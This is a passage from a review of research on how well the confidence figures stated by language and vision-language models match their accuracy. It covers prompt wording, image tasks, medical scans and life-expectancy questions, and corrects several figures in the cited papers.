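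The paper gives the mean ECE of Avg-Conf as 0.148, which is wrong. The six values average 0.115, as in the table above. In an appendix, 0.148 is also the average for the same method on GPT-3.5, so someone may have copied it from there. The correction matters a little because it puts Avg-Conf ahead of plain agreement on calibration instead of behind it.

The evidence for the top-K prompt has a similar problem. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, top-K's ECE is 0.196 in one table and 0.398 in another, and the figures for Date Understanding also differ. Top-K's average ECE is 0.178 with the two lower figures, clearly better than chain of thought's 0.250, but 0.246 with the two higher ones, which is almost the same as chain of thought's.

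The paper also makes a smaller claim, that tentative misleading hints work better than assertive ones. On StrategyQA, the tentative hints had a slightly better AUROC than the alternatives (0.620 against 0.614 and 0.608) but the worst ECE. These slips don't affect the main finding, that the models are overconfident under the plain prompt. The detailed results support it, and later studies have found the same thing.

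### How much the wording matters

In the same year, Tian and colleagues reported that stated confidence was fairly well calibrated, which seemed to contradict the findings of Xiong and colleagues. Yang and colleagues tested both teams' prompts on the same models and traced at least part of the disagreement to wording. Tian's prompt asks for a "best guess" and "the probability that it is correct", from 0 to 1, while Xiong's asks for a confidence from 0 to 100. Tian's prompt produced better calibrated figures, particularly in the larger models.

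Yang and colleagues compared 17 prompts and found that the best one depends on model size. For models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, asking for a probability instead of a "confidence score" helped most, and worked examples made things worse. Larger models did best with a long prompt that asked for a probability, listed sources of uncertainty to consider, and gave five sample answers with probabilities from 8% to 89%. Average ECE with this prompt was about 0.07. The confidence levels it produced separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than those from other prompts, so here too calibration improved much more than discrimination.

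Xiong and colleagues found that beginning the prompt with "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" made almost no difference to GPT-3.5's ECE, which was 0.274 with the first and 0.281 with the second. Direct instructions about the numbers had a larger effect. Zhou and colleagues told the model to be very cautious and "assign low confidence to most of your answers". On Object Counting, GPT-3.5 had been right about half the time when it stated 100%. With the new instruction, it was right about 90% of the time when it stated 100% and about 10% of the time when it stated 10%. Lower numbers will reduce the ECE of any overconfident model, but AUROC also rose by 29 points, so the model did not simply lower all its figures by the same amount.

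Zhou and colleagues turned this into a method. They ask each question five times, with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident, and multiply the mean confidence $\mu$ by the agreement among the answers and by a factor that shrinks as the confidences spread out:

$$c = \mu \times (\text{agreement}) \times \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the five confidences. If they are 60%, 70%, 90%, 95% and 100%, the mean is 83% and $\sigma$ is 15.4 points. With four of the five answers in agreement, the result is 0.83 × 0.8 × 0.84, or about 56%. For GPT-4 with chain of thought, the method raised average AUROC from 0.655 to 0.811 and cut ECE from 0.107 to 0.072. Because the result can never be above the mean, the method can overcorrect when a model is not very overconfident. It raised LLaMA 3's ECE on business ethics from 0.150 to 0.265 when the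 model answered without chain of thought.

The confidence scale also has an effect. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 gave slightly more informative confidence than the usual 0 to 100 in all seven models, including GPT-5.2, while a scale from 0 to 5 was the worst for every model. Giving GPT-5.2 the role of a calibrated forecaster had a negligible effect, which agrees with the earlier result on "confident" and "cautious" roles.

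It is less clear how sensitive current models are to small changes in wording. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for confidence in two nearly identical ways on 100 questions, and the two sets of figures had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. That suggests a stable ranking of the questions, but a wording that added ten points to every confidence figure would change calibration without lowering the correlation. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, on four question sets, stated confidence scored 0.986 for robustness when the part of the prompt requesting an answer changed and 0.913 when the part requesting a confidence changed. Verbal scales reduced robustness more than new number ranges or single changed words, especially in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

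### Do the models imitate people?

Xiong and colleagues suggest that models may have learned their way of stating confidence from human writing. People tend to use round numbers, saying "90% sure" more often than "63% sure". The researchers cite an earlier analysis by Kaitlyn Zhou, Dan Jurafsky and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who found similar patterns in the kind of text GPT models learn from.

This explanation is convincing for the choice of numbers. Dai and Wang gave models unusual ranges such as 0 to 73, where a fifth of the integers are multiples of five, yet between 71% and 83% of the replies were multiples of five. When the range was 3 to 38, up to a fifth of replies fell clearly outside it. A habit of writing certain numbers would explain both results, which would be unlikely if the models first judged their chances of being right and then converted them to the scale.

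The habit of rounding does not explain why the numbers are too high, since 60% is as round as 95%. Imitation could explain it if people mostly write about things they know, because a model would then learn to write "95%" from people who had good reason to be that confident. Xiong and colleagues did not test this, which would require comparing the confidence in training texts with the confidence a model states on the same topics.

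The results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues give the imitation explanation some indirect support. They also tested the six models before post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. At that point a model has learned only to continue text, so imitation should have the most influence on its answers. When these early versions had to write a percentage for each answer option, their ECE was already between 0.17 and 0.52. After post-training it rose in all six, to between 0.41 and 0.71, so imitation of human text can explain at most part of the overconfidence in the finished models.

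## Groot and Valdenegro-Toro 2024, and later tests with images

Xiong and colleagues tested language models only on text. After OpenAI and Google released models that also accept images, *Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) was one of the first studies to ask such models how confident they were in their answers about images. The study is small and grew out of Tobias Groot's bachelor thesis at the University of Groningen, but it introduced a set of photographs that a later study reused, and it found a clear case of underconfidence.

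### Six models, four tasks

In December 2023, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 (with 70 billion parameters) and Google's PaLM 2 to classify 100 phrases from film reviews as positive or negative and to solve 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. The two GPT models also labelled each word in 100 sentences as part of a name (of a person, organisation, place or something else) or not, a task called named-entity recognition. The researchers left LLaMA 2 and PaLM 2 out of this task because they could not do it without repeated instructions. Two vision-language models, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, answered questions about photographs. All the models had to give a confidence between 0 and 100% with each answer.

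| Task | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-4 | 92.0% | 78.5% | 13.5 | +13.5 |
| Sentiment | GPT-3.5 | 77.0% | 76.9% | 3.55 | +0.15 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA 2 | 91.0% | 80.6% | 13.4 | +10.4 |
| Sentiment | PaLM 2 | 90.0% | 79.4% | 14.0 | +10.6 |
| Maths | GPT-4 | 93.0% | 99.8% | 7.2 | −6.8 |
| Maths | GPT-3.5 | 25.0% | 99.8% | 74.8 | −74.8 |
| Maths | LLaMA 2 | 43.0% | 94.7% | 51.7 | −51.7 |
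| Maths | PaLM 2 | 56.0% | 99.6% | 43.6 | −43.6 |
| Names | GPT-4 | 95.3% | 97.9% | 2.53 | −2.58 |
| Names | GPT-3.5 | 82.7% | 95.5% | 12.7 | −12.7 |
| Photographs | GPT-4V | 51.2% | 62.6% | 11.3 | −11.3 |
| Photographs | Gemini Pro Vision | 50.0% | 88.4% | 38.4 | −38.4 |

The last two columns are in percentage points, so an ECE of 13.5 here is 0.135 on the scale most papers use. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro introduced the Net Calibration Error (NCE), which is negative for an overconfident model.

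On the text tasks, mean confidence varied with the task but hardly at all with the model. All four models averaged between 77% and 81% confidence on sentiment, although their accuracy ranged from 77% to 92%. GPT-3.5 looks best calibrated there because it was the least accurate. On maths, all four averaged between 95% and 100% confidence, and GPT-4 looks best calibrated because it was by far the most accurate. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro ask whether GPT-4's better calibration is "merely a byproduct of its higher accuracy", and their table suggests that it mostly is.

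The underconfidence on sentiment is too large to be due to chance. GPT-4 got 92 of 100 phrases right, which gives a 95% interval for its accuracy of about 85% to 96%, and its mean confidence was 78.5%. LLaMA 2 and PaLM 2 were also underconfident, by margins that chance does not easily explain. The study did not test why, but the models may have reported the strength of the sentiment instead of their confidence, giving mildly positive phrases 70% even when the label was obvious.

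In a related test in the paper, the models rated how positive each of 100 sentences was, from 0 to 1, and GPT-4's ratings were off by 0.086 on average. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro count this as good uncertainty estimation, but the result has a similar ambiguity, because a rating of 0.5 can be a confident judgement that a review is lukewarm.

### Net Calibration Error is the confidence gap with its sign reversed

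To show the direction of the miscalibration, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro took the formula for ECE and dropped the absolute value:

$$\text{NCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \big( \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big)$$

(The printed version divides by the number of bins $M$ instead of the number of answers $n$, but the reported values fit $n$.)

Without the absolute value, the bins no longer matter. The number of answers in a bin times its accuracy is the number of right answers in that bin, and the number of answers times the mean confidence is the sum of their confidences. Adding up over all bins gives every right answer and every confidence exactly once:

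$$\text{NCE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i = \text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}$$

For GPT-3.5 on maths, the score is 25.0 − 99.8 = −74.8, as in the table. This is the confidence gap with the opposite sign, and it can be computed without bins.

NCE is still useful alongside ECE, because together they show how much of the calibration error comes from underconfident bins ($U$) and how much from overconfident ones ($O$). ECE = $U + O$ and NCE = $U - O$. For LLaMA 2 on sentiment, $U$ = (13.4 + 10.4)/2 = 11.9 and $O$ = 1.5, which means it was underconfident at nearly every confidence level. For GPT-3.5, $U$ = 1.85 and $O$ = 1.70, so small errors in both directions nearly cancel in NCE. It follows from the equations that NCE can never be larger than ECE in absolute size, so GPT-4's scores on names, an ECE of 2.53 and an NCE of −2.58, must contain a small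 error.

### How much the text results can bear

The maths prompt told the models to give only the answer, without intermediate steps. This lowers accuracy a great deal. With a chain of thought, GPT-3.5 had solved about 80% of such problems in tests by Xiong and colleagues. A model with a good sense of its limits would have lowered its confidence when it could not write out its working, so a stated confidence of 99.8% is still a failure. But the 75-point gap between confidence and accuracy comes from a way of using GPT-3.5 that few people would choose. GPT-3.5 got all five of the maths problems printed as examples wrong and stated 100% confidence each time.

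The accuracy on names has a different problem because most of the words are easy. In the five sentences the paper prints, 46 of the 54 words aren't part of any name, so a program that always answered "no name" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 82.7% on the full task. A high average confidence is therefore easy to justify, and it doesn't show how well the models judged the difficult words.

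Groot and Valdenegro-Toro ran each task once per model, so they could not measure how much the figures vary between runs. They also gave each model the maths problems one after another, repeating the instructions every ten questions. If earlier replies stayed in the context, a model that had just written "100%" several times could have continued the pattern. Nearly all the confidence values on maths were so high that most bins were empty. For three of the four models, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins is exactly 1 or −1 with a p-value of 1, as happens when only two bins contain any answers.

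### The photographs from Japan

For the image task, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro built a dataset called Japanese Uncertain Scenes. It has 42 questions about 39 photographs, three of which have two questions each. The photographs came from Valdenegro-Toro's private collection and had never been online, so the models could not have seen them in training. Some questions ask where the picture was taken or what it shows, and many ask for a count. Some are meant to mislead, with pictures of drawn sushi, dolls that look like babies, and Tokyo Tower, where the question is whether it is the Eiffel Tower. For seven questions, such as the number of birds in a dense flock, the answer key gives no number and lists 0% confidence as the ideal reply.

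GPT-4V sometimes acknowledged that it could not give an accurate answer. When asked to count the birds in the flock, it replied that an exact count was not feasible and stated 0% confidence, while Gemini Pro Vision answered 100 birds with 80% confidence. For a picture of five octopuses, GPT-4V counted one and Gemini Pro Vision counted two, both with 100% confidence.

With about 42 answers per model, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. Gemini's overconfidence of 38 points is far outside that margin, but GPT-4V's 11 points could be due to chance. GPT-4V's refusals also make its measured overconfidence slightly smaller, because an answer of "cannot tell, 0%" counts as a wrong answer with perfectly matching confidence. If it answered all seven impossible questions this way, its overconfidence on the rest was about 14 points.

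### Ranges instead of percentages

A count is rarely exactly right, so a single percentage is an awkward way to express doubt about it. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro also asked for a range that would contain the true number with 95% probability. They tried this on six questions and print the replies to five:

| Photograph | Right number | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desserts | 20–30 | 0–2 | 11–17 |
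| Pieces of sushi | 201 | 155–159 | 155–165 |
| Octopuses | 5 | 1–1 | 1–1 |
| Prayer plaques or shrine gates | 30–35 | 99–121 | 37–47 |
| Lamps | 23 | 12–22 | 15–19 |

(The paper labels the fourth row with the number of the baby dolls, where the right answer is 0. Two other photographs have 30 to 35 objects.)

None of the ten ranges contains the right number. The models did slightly better when asked for a mean and a standard deviation. The right number was within one standard deviation of the mean in two of the ten replies, but good calibration would put it there in about seven. The answers in the two formats also contradict each other. For the photograph in the fourth row, GPT-4V gave a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 5, which implies a 95% range of about 26 to 46, but when asked for the range directly, it answered 99 to 121. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro treat these results as a proof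 of concept and draw no conclusions from them.

Valdenegro-Toro and two Groningen colleagues ran a larger test in *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025). They gave GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus 13 counting questions from the same dataset, each with the original photograph and 15 degraded versions. The models' 95% ranges contained the right number less than 25% of the time in most conditions, even with clean pictures. One question had no right answer, which lowers the best possible score only to 92%. The models' single best guess was often reasonably close, but the range around it was far too narrow. Of 208 requests each, GPT-4V refused only nine, Gemini two and Claude none.

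The problem is not specific to pictures. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used 500 written estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, where the answer is a power of ten. They asked small commercial models for ranges at several levels of confidence. Ranges that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time on average. GPT-4o mini's results were nearly the same whatever the level:

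| Requested level | Stated range contains the answer | Range from token probabilities contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the last column, the researchers converted the first token's probabilities into a distribution over possible answers and built the range from that distribution. The token probabilities therefore reflected more uncertainty than the model's stated ranges did.

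Epstein and colleagues propose that a model sees only a slice of its own distribution, as if through a tunnel. If the slice holds a share $\beta$ of the probability and the model reports the central $1-\alpha$ of the slice, the range contains the truth with probability

$$\beta(1-\alpha)$$

With $\beta$ = 0.65, this gives 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, roughly what GPT-4o mini achieved. But the model may just write a range of typical width, largely regardless of the requested level. This simpler explanation fits just as well, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

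The ranges are easy to correct if graded questions are available. Epstein and colleagues used 500 graded questions to measure how far each true answer lay outside the model's range, counting the distance as negative when the answer lay inside. For a 99% target, they sorted the distances, took the 496th smallest, and widened every new range by that amount at both ends. With this method, called conformal prediction, the ranges contained the true answer about as often as stated. The method assumes that new questions resemble the graded ones, and it widens even the ranges that were already wide enough.

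Token probabilities do not always reveal the uncertainty that a model's stated confidence leaves out. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the LLaVA model, shown a picture of three baseball players, answered "Four" with a token probability of 92%. When the researchers sampled several replies, the model often switched between three and four, so for counts like this one, checking whether the samples agreed was a better way to detect a possible error than token probability.

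### Blurred and noisy pictures

Borszukovszki and colleagues tested whether confidence falls when a picture gets harder to read. Besides the counting questions, they used 36 easy questions about everyday scenes and the 29 other questions about Japan. They degraded each picture with random noise, blur or JPEG compression, at five levels of severity, and asked the models for a confidence between 0 and 100%. In the easy task, all three models were overconfident on average at every level. As the pictures got worse, accuracy fell but confidence stayed fairly stable, so calibration error grew.

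The size of the effect depended on the questions. On the Japanese photographs, a linear fit across the six severity levels, including the original image, explained 68% to 95% of the variation in ECE. On the easy questions, it explained as little as 11%, for Gemini with blurred pictures, because accuracy barely dropped. Confidence did vary somewhat. As blur increased in one photograph, Claude's answer changed from the correct bridge in Kyoto to Lake Como in Italy, and its confidence fell, but never below 60%.

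GPT-4V had the lowest calibration error and also refused most often on the hard questions. Borszukovszki and colleagues removed refusals from the calculation, whereas in the earlier study a reply with 0% confidence counted as a wrong answer. This is reasonable, but it means that a model that refuses the hardest pictures is scored on easier ones. The sample is also effectively smaller than the total of more than 3,700 answers suggests, because they come from 78 questions, each repeated in 16 versions with three models, and many share the same difficulties.

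*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open-weight model, had to identify the dishes in 100 food photographs, choosing from four options for each. In normal light it was right 99% of the time. In simulated near-darkness its accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its mean stated confidence was still 87%.

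Ferdous concludes from other conditions that token probability reveals errors that stated confidence misses. On clean pictures, the AUROC was 0.92 for token probability and 0.49 for stated confidence, but only one of the 100 answers was wrong, so both scores depend on where that answer ranked. In near-darkness, the only condition with many errors, stated confidence scored 0.68 and token probability 0.62, with wide, overlapping intervals. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025) provides better support for the claim. It compared three models on three sets of questions about images and found both token probability and sample agreement more reliable than stated confidence.

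Overconfidence has not clearly gone away in newer commercial models. In *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 30 images with added noise or covered areas. It described the visual evidence for its answers in detail, but its confidence stayed near the maximum when mild damage weakened that evidence. The test shows that this happens, but 30 images are too few to estimate how often.

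### A broader comparison of vision-language models

Small sets of photographs cannot settle how models differ. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, tested a dozen or so models on large existing benchmarks, always with a chain of thought before the answer and the confidence. MMMU-Pro has university-level questions with images, Visual SimpleQA tests factual knowledge about pictures, and MathVision contains maths problems with diagrams. These are some of the results, each as accuracy and ECE:

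| Model | MMMU-Pro | Visual SimpleQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7%, 0.047 | 73.6%, 0.085 | 56.0%, 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7%, 0.174 | 66.5%, 0.069 | 52.4%, 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4%, 0.245 | 70.6%, 0.145 | 51.0%, 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0%, 0.321 | 67.1%, 0.275 | 43.0%, 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8%, 0.392 | 49.6%, 0.371 | 40.8%, 0.580 |
| Kimi-VL Thinking | 45.2%, 0.433 | 39.3%, 0.476 | 30.5%, 0.598 |
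| Kimi-VL Instruct | 38.7%, 0.492 | 35.3%, 0.421 | 28.3%, 0.612 |

OpenAI's o3 is the exception in this table, and higher accuracy explains little of its lead. On MMMU-Pro it was only 3 points more accurate than o1, but its ECE was a fifth as large. Mean confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the ECE, so o3's mean confidence on MathVision was at most 67%. Accuracy plus ECE comes to about 97% for GPT-4.1, which was overconfident at most levels. So o3 stated lower confidence on hard problems, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had not done in 2023.

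Xuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to visual reasoning, because o3 and o4-mini can work with the image itself during their chain of thought, whereas o1 and Kimi-VL Thinking reason only in text. The evidence for this is weak, because o3 and o4-mini also differ from o1 in other ways, and OpenAI has not published how it trained them. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the causes. Reasoning in text made little difference for Kimi-VL, since the Thinking version had a lower ECE on two of the three benchmarks above and a higher one on Visual SimpleQA.

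They also used IsoBench, which presents each problem both as a picture and as text, such as a function shown as a graph or written as a formula. Most models were much better calibrated with text. Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.353 on maths with pictures and 0.008 with formulas. The formulas were easy for the model, so its usual high confidence was justified, but it kept much of that confidence when it made errors with pictures. Across all subjects, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.216 with pictures and 0.131 with text.

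The claim that visual reasoning models are consistently better calibrated fails on some parts of IsoBench. On science questions in text form, o3's ECE was 0.113, compared with 0.024 for GPT-4.1 and 0.033 for o1. On maths questions in text form, it was 0.075 for o3 and 0.007 for each of the other two. If the questions were easy for all three models, a model that always claimed near-certainty would have a very low ECE, and o3's caution may have made it underconfident.

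Putting the whole question inside the image worsened both accuracy and calibration, even for o3. Xuan and colleagues tried to help the models with a two-stage prompt, in which the model first describes the picture and states its confidence in that description, then answers the question with that in mind. On IsoBench, this lowered Qwen2.5-VL 72B's ECE from 0.431 to 0.365. Accuracy also rose from 53.7% to 57.0%, which accounts for about half of that drop in ECE.

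*Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* reports a seemingly opposite result. Its models answered fewer questions correctly when given an image along with the text, but their confidence also fell, and overall they judged their own knowledge better than the corresponding text-only models did. The two studies used different models and measures, so whether images make overconfidence worse probably depends on the case.

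### Medical images in 2026

Much of the recent work concerns medical images, where a confident error can harm a patient. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the older GPT-4o on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean teaching website. Every case had ultrasound images, and some also had other scans. The site's users, mostly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59%.

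The researchers asked each question 20 times and compared several ways of estimating confidence. The combined score in the last column is the share of replies that gave a particular answer, multiplied by the mean confidence stated in those replies. If 12 of 20 replies choose the same diagnosis with a mean confidence of 80%, the score is 0.6 × 80% = 48%.

| Model | Accuracy, first answer | AUROC, stated in first answer | AUROC, agreement among 20 | AUROC, combined |
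|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 48.9% | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

Gemini was the best at diagnosis, but its stated confidence in a single answer was almost useless for finding its errors. Agreement among its replies was good at finding them, and the 95% intervals for the two measures do not overlap. For GPT-5 and Claude, one stated confidence was about as informative as 20 replies. Han and colleagues recommend the combined score, which was the only measure to do better than chance for GPT-4o. But with 94 cases, the margins of error are about 0.1 either way, so the combined score's small lead over agreement alone could be due to chance. For Claude, the first stated confidence scored higher than the combined score. The combined score had an ECE of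 0.098 for GPT-5, 0.122 for Gemini and 0.192 for Claude.

*Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) used far more images, 4,102, but tested six smaller models with downloadable weights. The models answered multiple-choice questions about single slices from brain scans, such as whether a tumour was visible and on which side. The correct answers came from existing scan records and from experts' outlines of tumours.

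| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence when wrong | Wrong with at least 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 67.0% | 0.307 | 96.8% | 33.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 57.1% | 0.381 | 94.9% | 42.8% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 56.7% | 0.361 | 91.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 56.3% | 0.272 | 81.9% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.1% | 0.404 | 92.2% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 51.4% | 0.361 | 84.4% | 35.7% |

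The last column is a share of all answers, so it can be compared with the error rate. Gemma 4 was wrong 33.0% of the time, almost always with at least 80% confidence, so a threshold at that level would have caught almost none of its errors. About one in six of Qwen2.5-VL 7B's errors had confidence below 80%. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with extra training on medical data, detected tumours better than Gemma 3 but was even more confident when wrong.

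Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point out that one slice without clinical context is an unusually hard test, and all six models were close to guessing when asked which side a tumour was on. The difficulty lowers accuracy and so raises the measured overconfidence, but it does not justify the models' confidence, since a model guessing among four options could report low confidence.

Several other studies compared mean confidence in right and wrong answers. *CardioLens* (2026) used heart scans, *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* used electrocardiograms, and *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* used children's wrist X-rays with models from 2024:

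| Images | Model | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart scans | Gemma 4 31B | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| Heart scans | InternVL3.5 38B | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Electrocardiograms | ChatGPT | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| Electrocardiograms | Gemini | 93.9% | 92.7% |
| Wrist X-rays | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Wrist X-rays | GPT-4o | 56.1% | 65.4% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro stated a confidence of exactly 90% for 99.4% of the X-rays. GPT-4o mostly gave high numbers when it saw a fracture and low ones when it did not, as if asked how likely a fracture was, so its lower figures do not reflect caution. In the heart study, models could request more scans before deciding. Gemma's mean confidence rose from 78% to 90% over the rounds, but its final confidence did not distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones.

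These results do not support a ranking of developers. Gemini was more overconfident than ChatGPT on electrocardiograms, but on chest X-rays *HalluCXR* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.411 for GPT-5.1. Some models are well calibrated on particular tasks. In *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*, GPT-5 Mini gave the probability that a tumour was malignant, and its accuracy was 89.2% and its ECE 0.053. With the same prompt, the ECE was 0.092 for GPT-5 and 0.194 for GPT-5.2, so the newest model was the worst calibrated of the three.

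### Confidence that ignores the model's own doubts

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on the reasoning it has just written. They searched Qwen3-VL-4B's chains of thought for phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of them. They cut the text off at each phrase, once just before it and once at the end of its sentence, and both times asked the model for its confidence in the same answer. The two confidences differed by no more than 2 points in 78.5% of the comparisons, and confidence did not generally fall after an expression of doubt.

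They also hid parts of the model's reasoning from it when it chose a confidence level. Confidence fell modestly when they hid up to three quarters of the text, but returned to about its original level or higher when they hid all of it. Reasoning is never hidden this way in normal use, so the result of hiding all of it is hard to interpret. The test with hesitations is more natural and suggests the same weakness.

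A model can have this weakness despite a low ECE. The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL that other researchers had trained specifically for calibration. Its ECE was 0.081, better than nearly all the figures for medical images above, but its average confidence was slightly higher without access to its own reasoning than with it.

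## Michael et al. 2026: overconfidence rises with difficulty

Studies disagree about the size and sometimes the direction of the confidence gap, and much of the disagreement comes from the questions they use. Michael and colleagues tested this with 11 models and six sets of questions, including a new set that let them vary the difficulty while keeping everything else the same. They preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

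### Overconfident on logic, underconfident on science and reading

BoolQ consists of true-or-false trivia and SciQ of multiple-choice science questions. SAT-EN and LSAT-AR come from American admission tests. SAT-EN has questions about reading passages, and LSAT-AR has logic puzzles, such as working out which students can give talks on which days. In HaluEval, the models rated ready-made answers that the prompt presented as the model's own. About half of these answers were deliberately false. LifeEval, the new set, is about life expectancy.

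Averaging the published figures for the 11 models gives these results:

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic) | 86 | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 |
| HaluEval (ready-made answers) | 1,790 | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 |
| BoolQ (trivia) | 2,503 | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 |
| LifeEval (life expectancy) | 751 | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 |
| SciQ (science) | 995 | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 |
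| SAT-EN (reading) | 173 | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 |

Weighting the sets by their number of questions gives 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both figures are lower than in the headline result, but the gap is still nine points. HaluEval may explain why the figures differ. If a model gives a ready-made answer a 10% chance of being right, the headline figures may count that as 90% confidence that the answer is wrong.

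The average for the logic puzzles isn't representative of any model, because the models fell into two groups. Four of them (o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) solved 95% to 97% of the puzzles, with a mean confidence of 94%. The other seven solved between 29% and 45%, but their mean confidence was still 78%. Nearly all the overconfidence came from these seven models, for which the puzzles were hard.

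OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on most of the sets. On trivia, science and logic, its mean confidence was between 81% and 83%, while its accuracy ranged from 86% to 98%. On the reading questions, it stated 76% confidence and was right 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was overconfident on HaluEval, where its confidence in the ready-made answers averaged 96%.

The logic result rests on only 86 of the 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept a question only if all 11 models gave a usable answer. If some models ran out of space on the longest problems, the remaining puzzles may be easier than the full set. An accuracy of 40% on 86 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the weaker models' overconfidence of roughly 40 points is still far too large to be due to chance.

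The researchers also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". This removed some of the clearest expressions of doubt, but 54 replies are too few to change the averages much.

A bigger problem is that the six sets differ in more than difficulty. On BoolQ the models gave one confidence figure, while on SciQ and SAT-EN they had to divide 100% among four options, which may have lowered their confidence in the chosen one. The format could therefore explain some of the underconfidence on the easy sets. LifeEval avoids this problem because all its questions have the same form.

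### LifeEval step by step

Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death, then states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The questions range from very hard at a one-year margin to easy at a twenty-year margin.

The true chance comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For each sex and age $j$, the tables give the probability $q_j$ of dying before the next birthday. A person aged $a$ reaches age $i$ by surviving every year in between, so the chance of that is

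$$S_i = (1-q_a)(1-q_{a+1}) \cdots (1-q_{i-1})$$

The chance of dying at exactly age $i$ is $S_i q_i$. For a guess $k$ and a margin $r$, Michael and colleagues add up these chances over all the ages that count as correct:

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i q_i = S_{k-r} - S_{k+r+1}$$

The sum simplifies because $S_i q_i$ is the share of people alive at age $i$ minus the share alive a year later, so all the middle terms cancel.

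The paper's sample item asks for the age at which an American man who has lived at least 25 years will die, with a margin of five years. The model guesses 78 and states 35% confidence, so it is correct if he dies aged 73 to 83. Suppose that of 1,000 men alive at 25, 690 reach 73 and 420 reach 84. Then 270 die within the range, the true chance is 27%, and the model is overconfident by 8 percentage points.

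This method has two advantages over an ordinary test. It gives the true chance of success for every single guess, which an ordinary test can only estimate from many answers. It also yields a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models. For each question there is a best possible guess, and the lower its chance of being correct, the harder the question. (Michael and colleagues had originally planned to score each guess as simply right or wrong, and they list the change as a departure from their preregistration.)

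The best possible guesses would have been correct 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the 11 models came close, averaging between 53.0% and 54.5%. Differences in accuracy, which complicate most comparisons of calibration, therefore hardly matter here.

With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, they stated 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. They lowered their confidence for the harder questions, but only by 46 points, while the true chance fell by 82.

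### Why the average gap depends on the choice of questions

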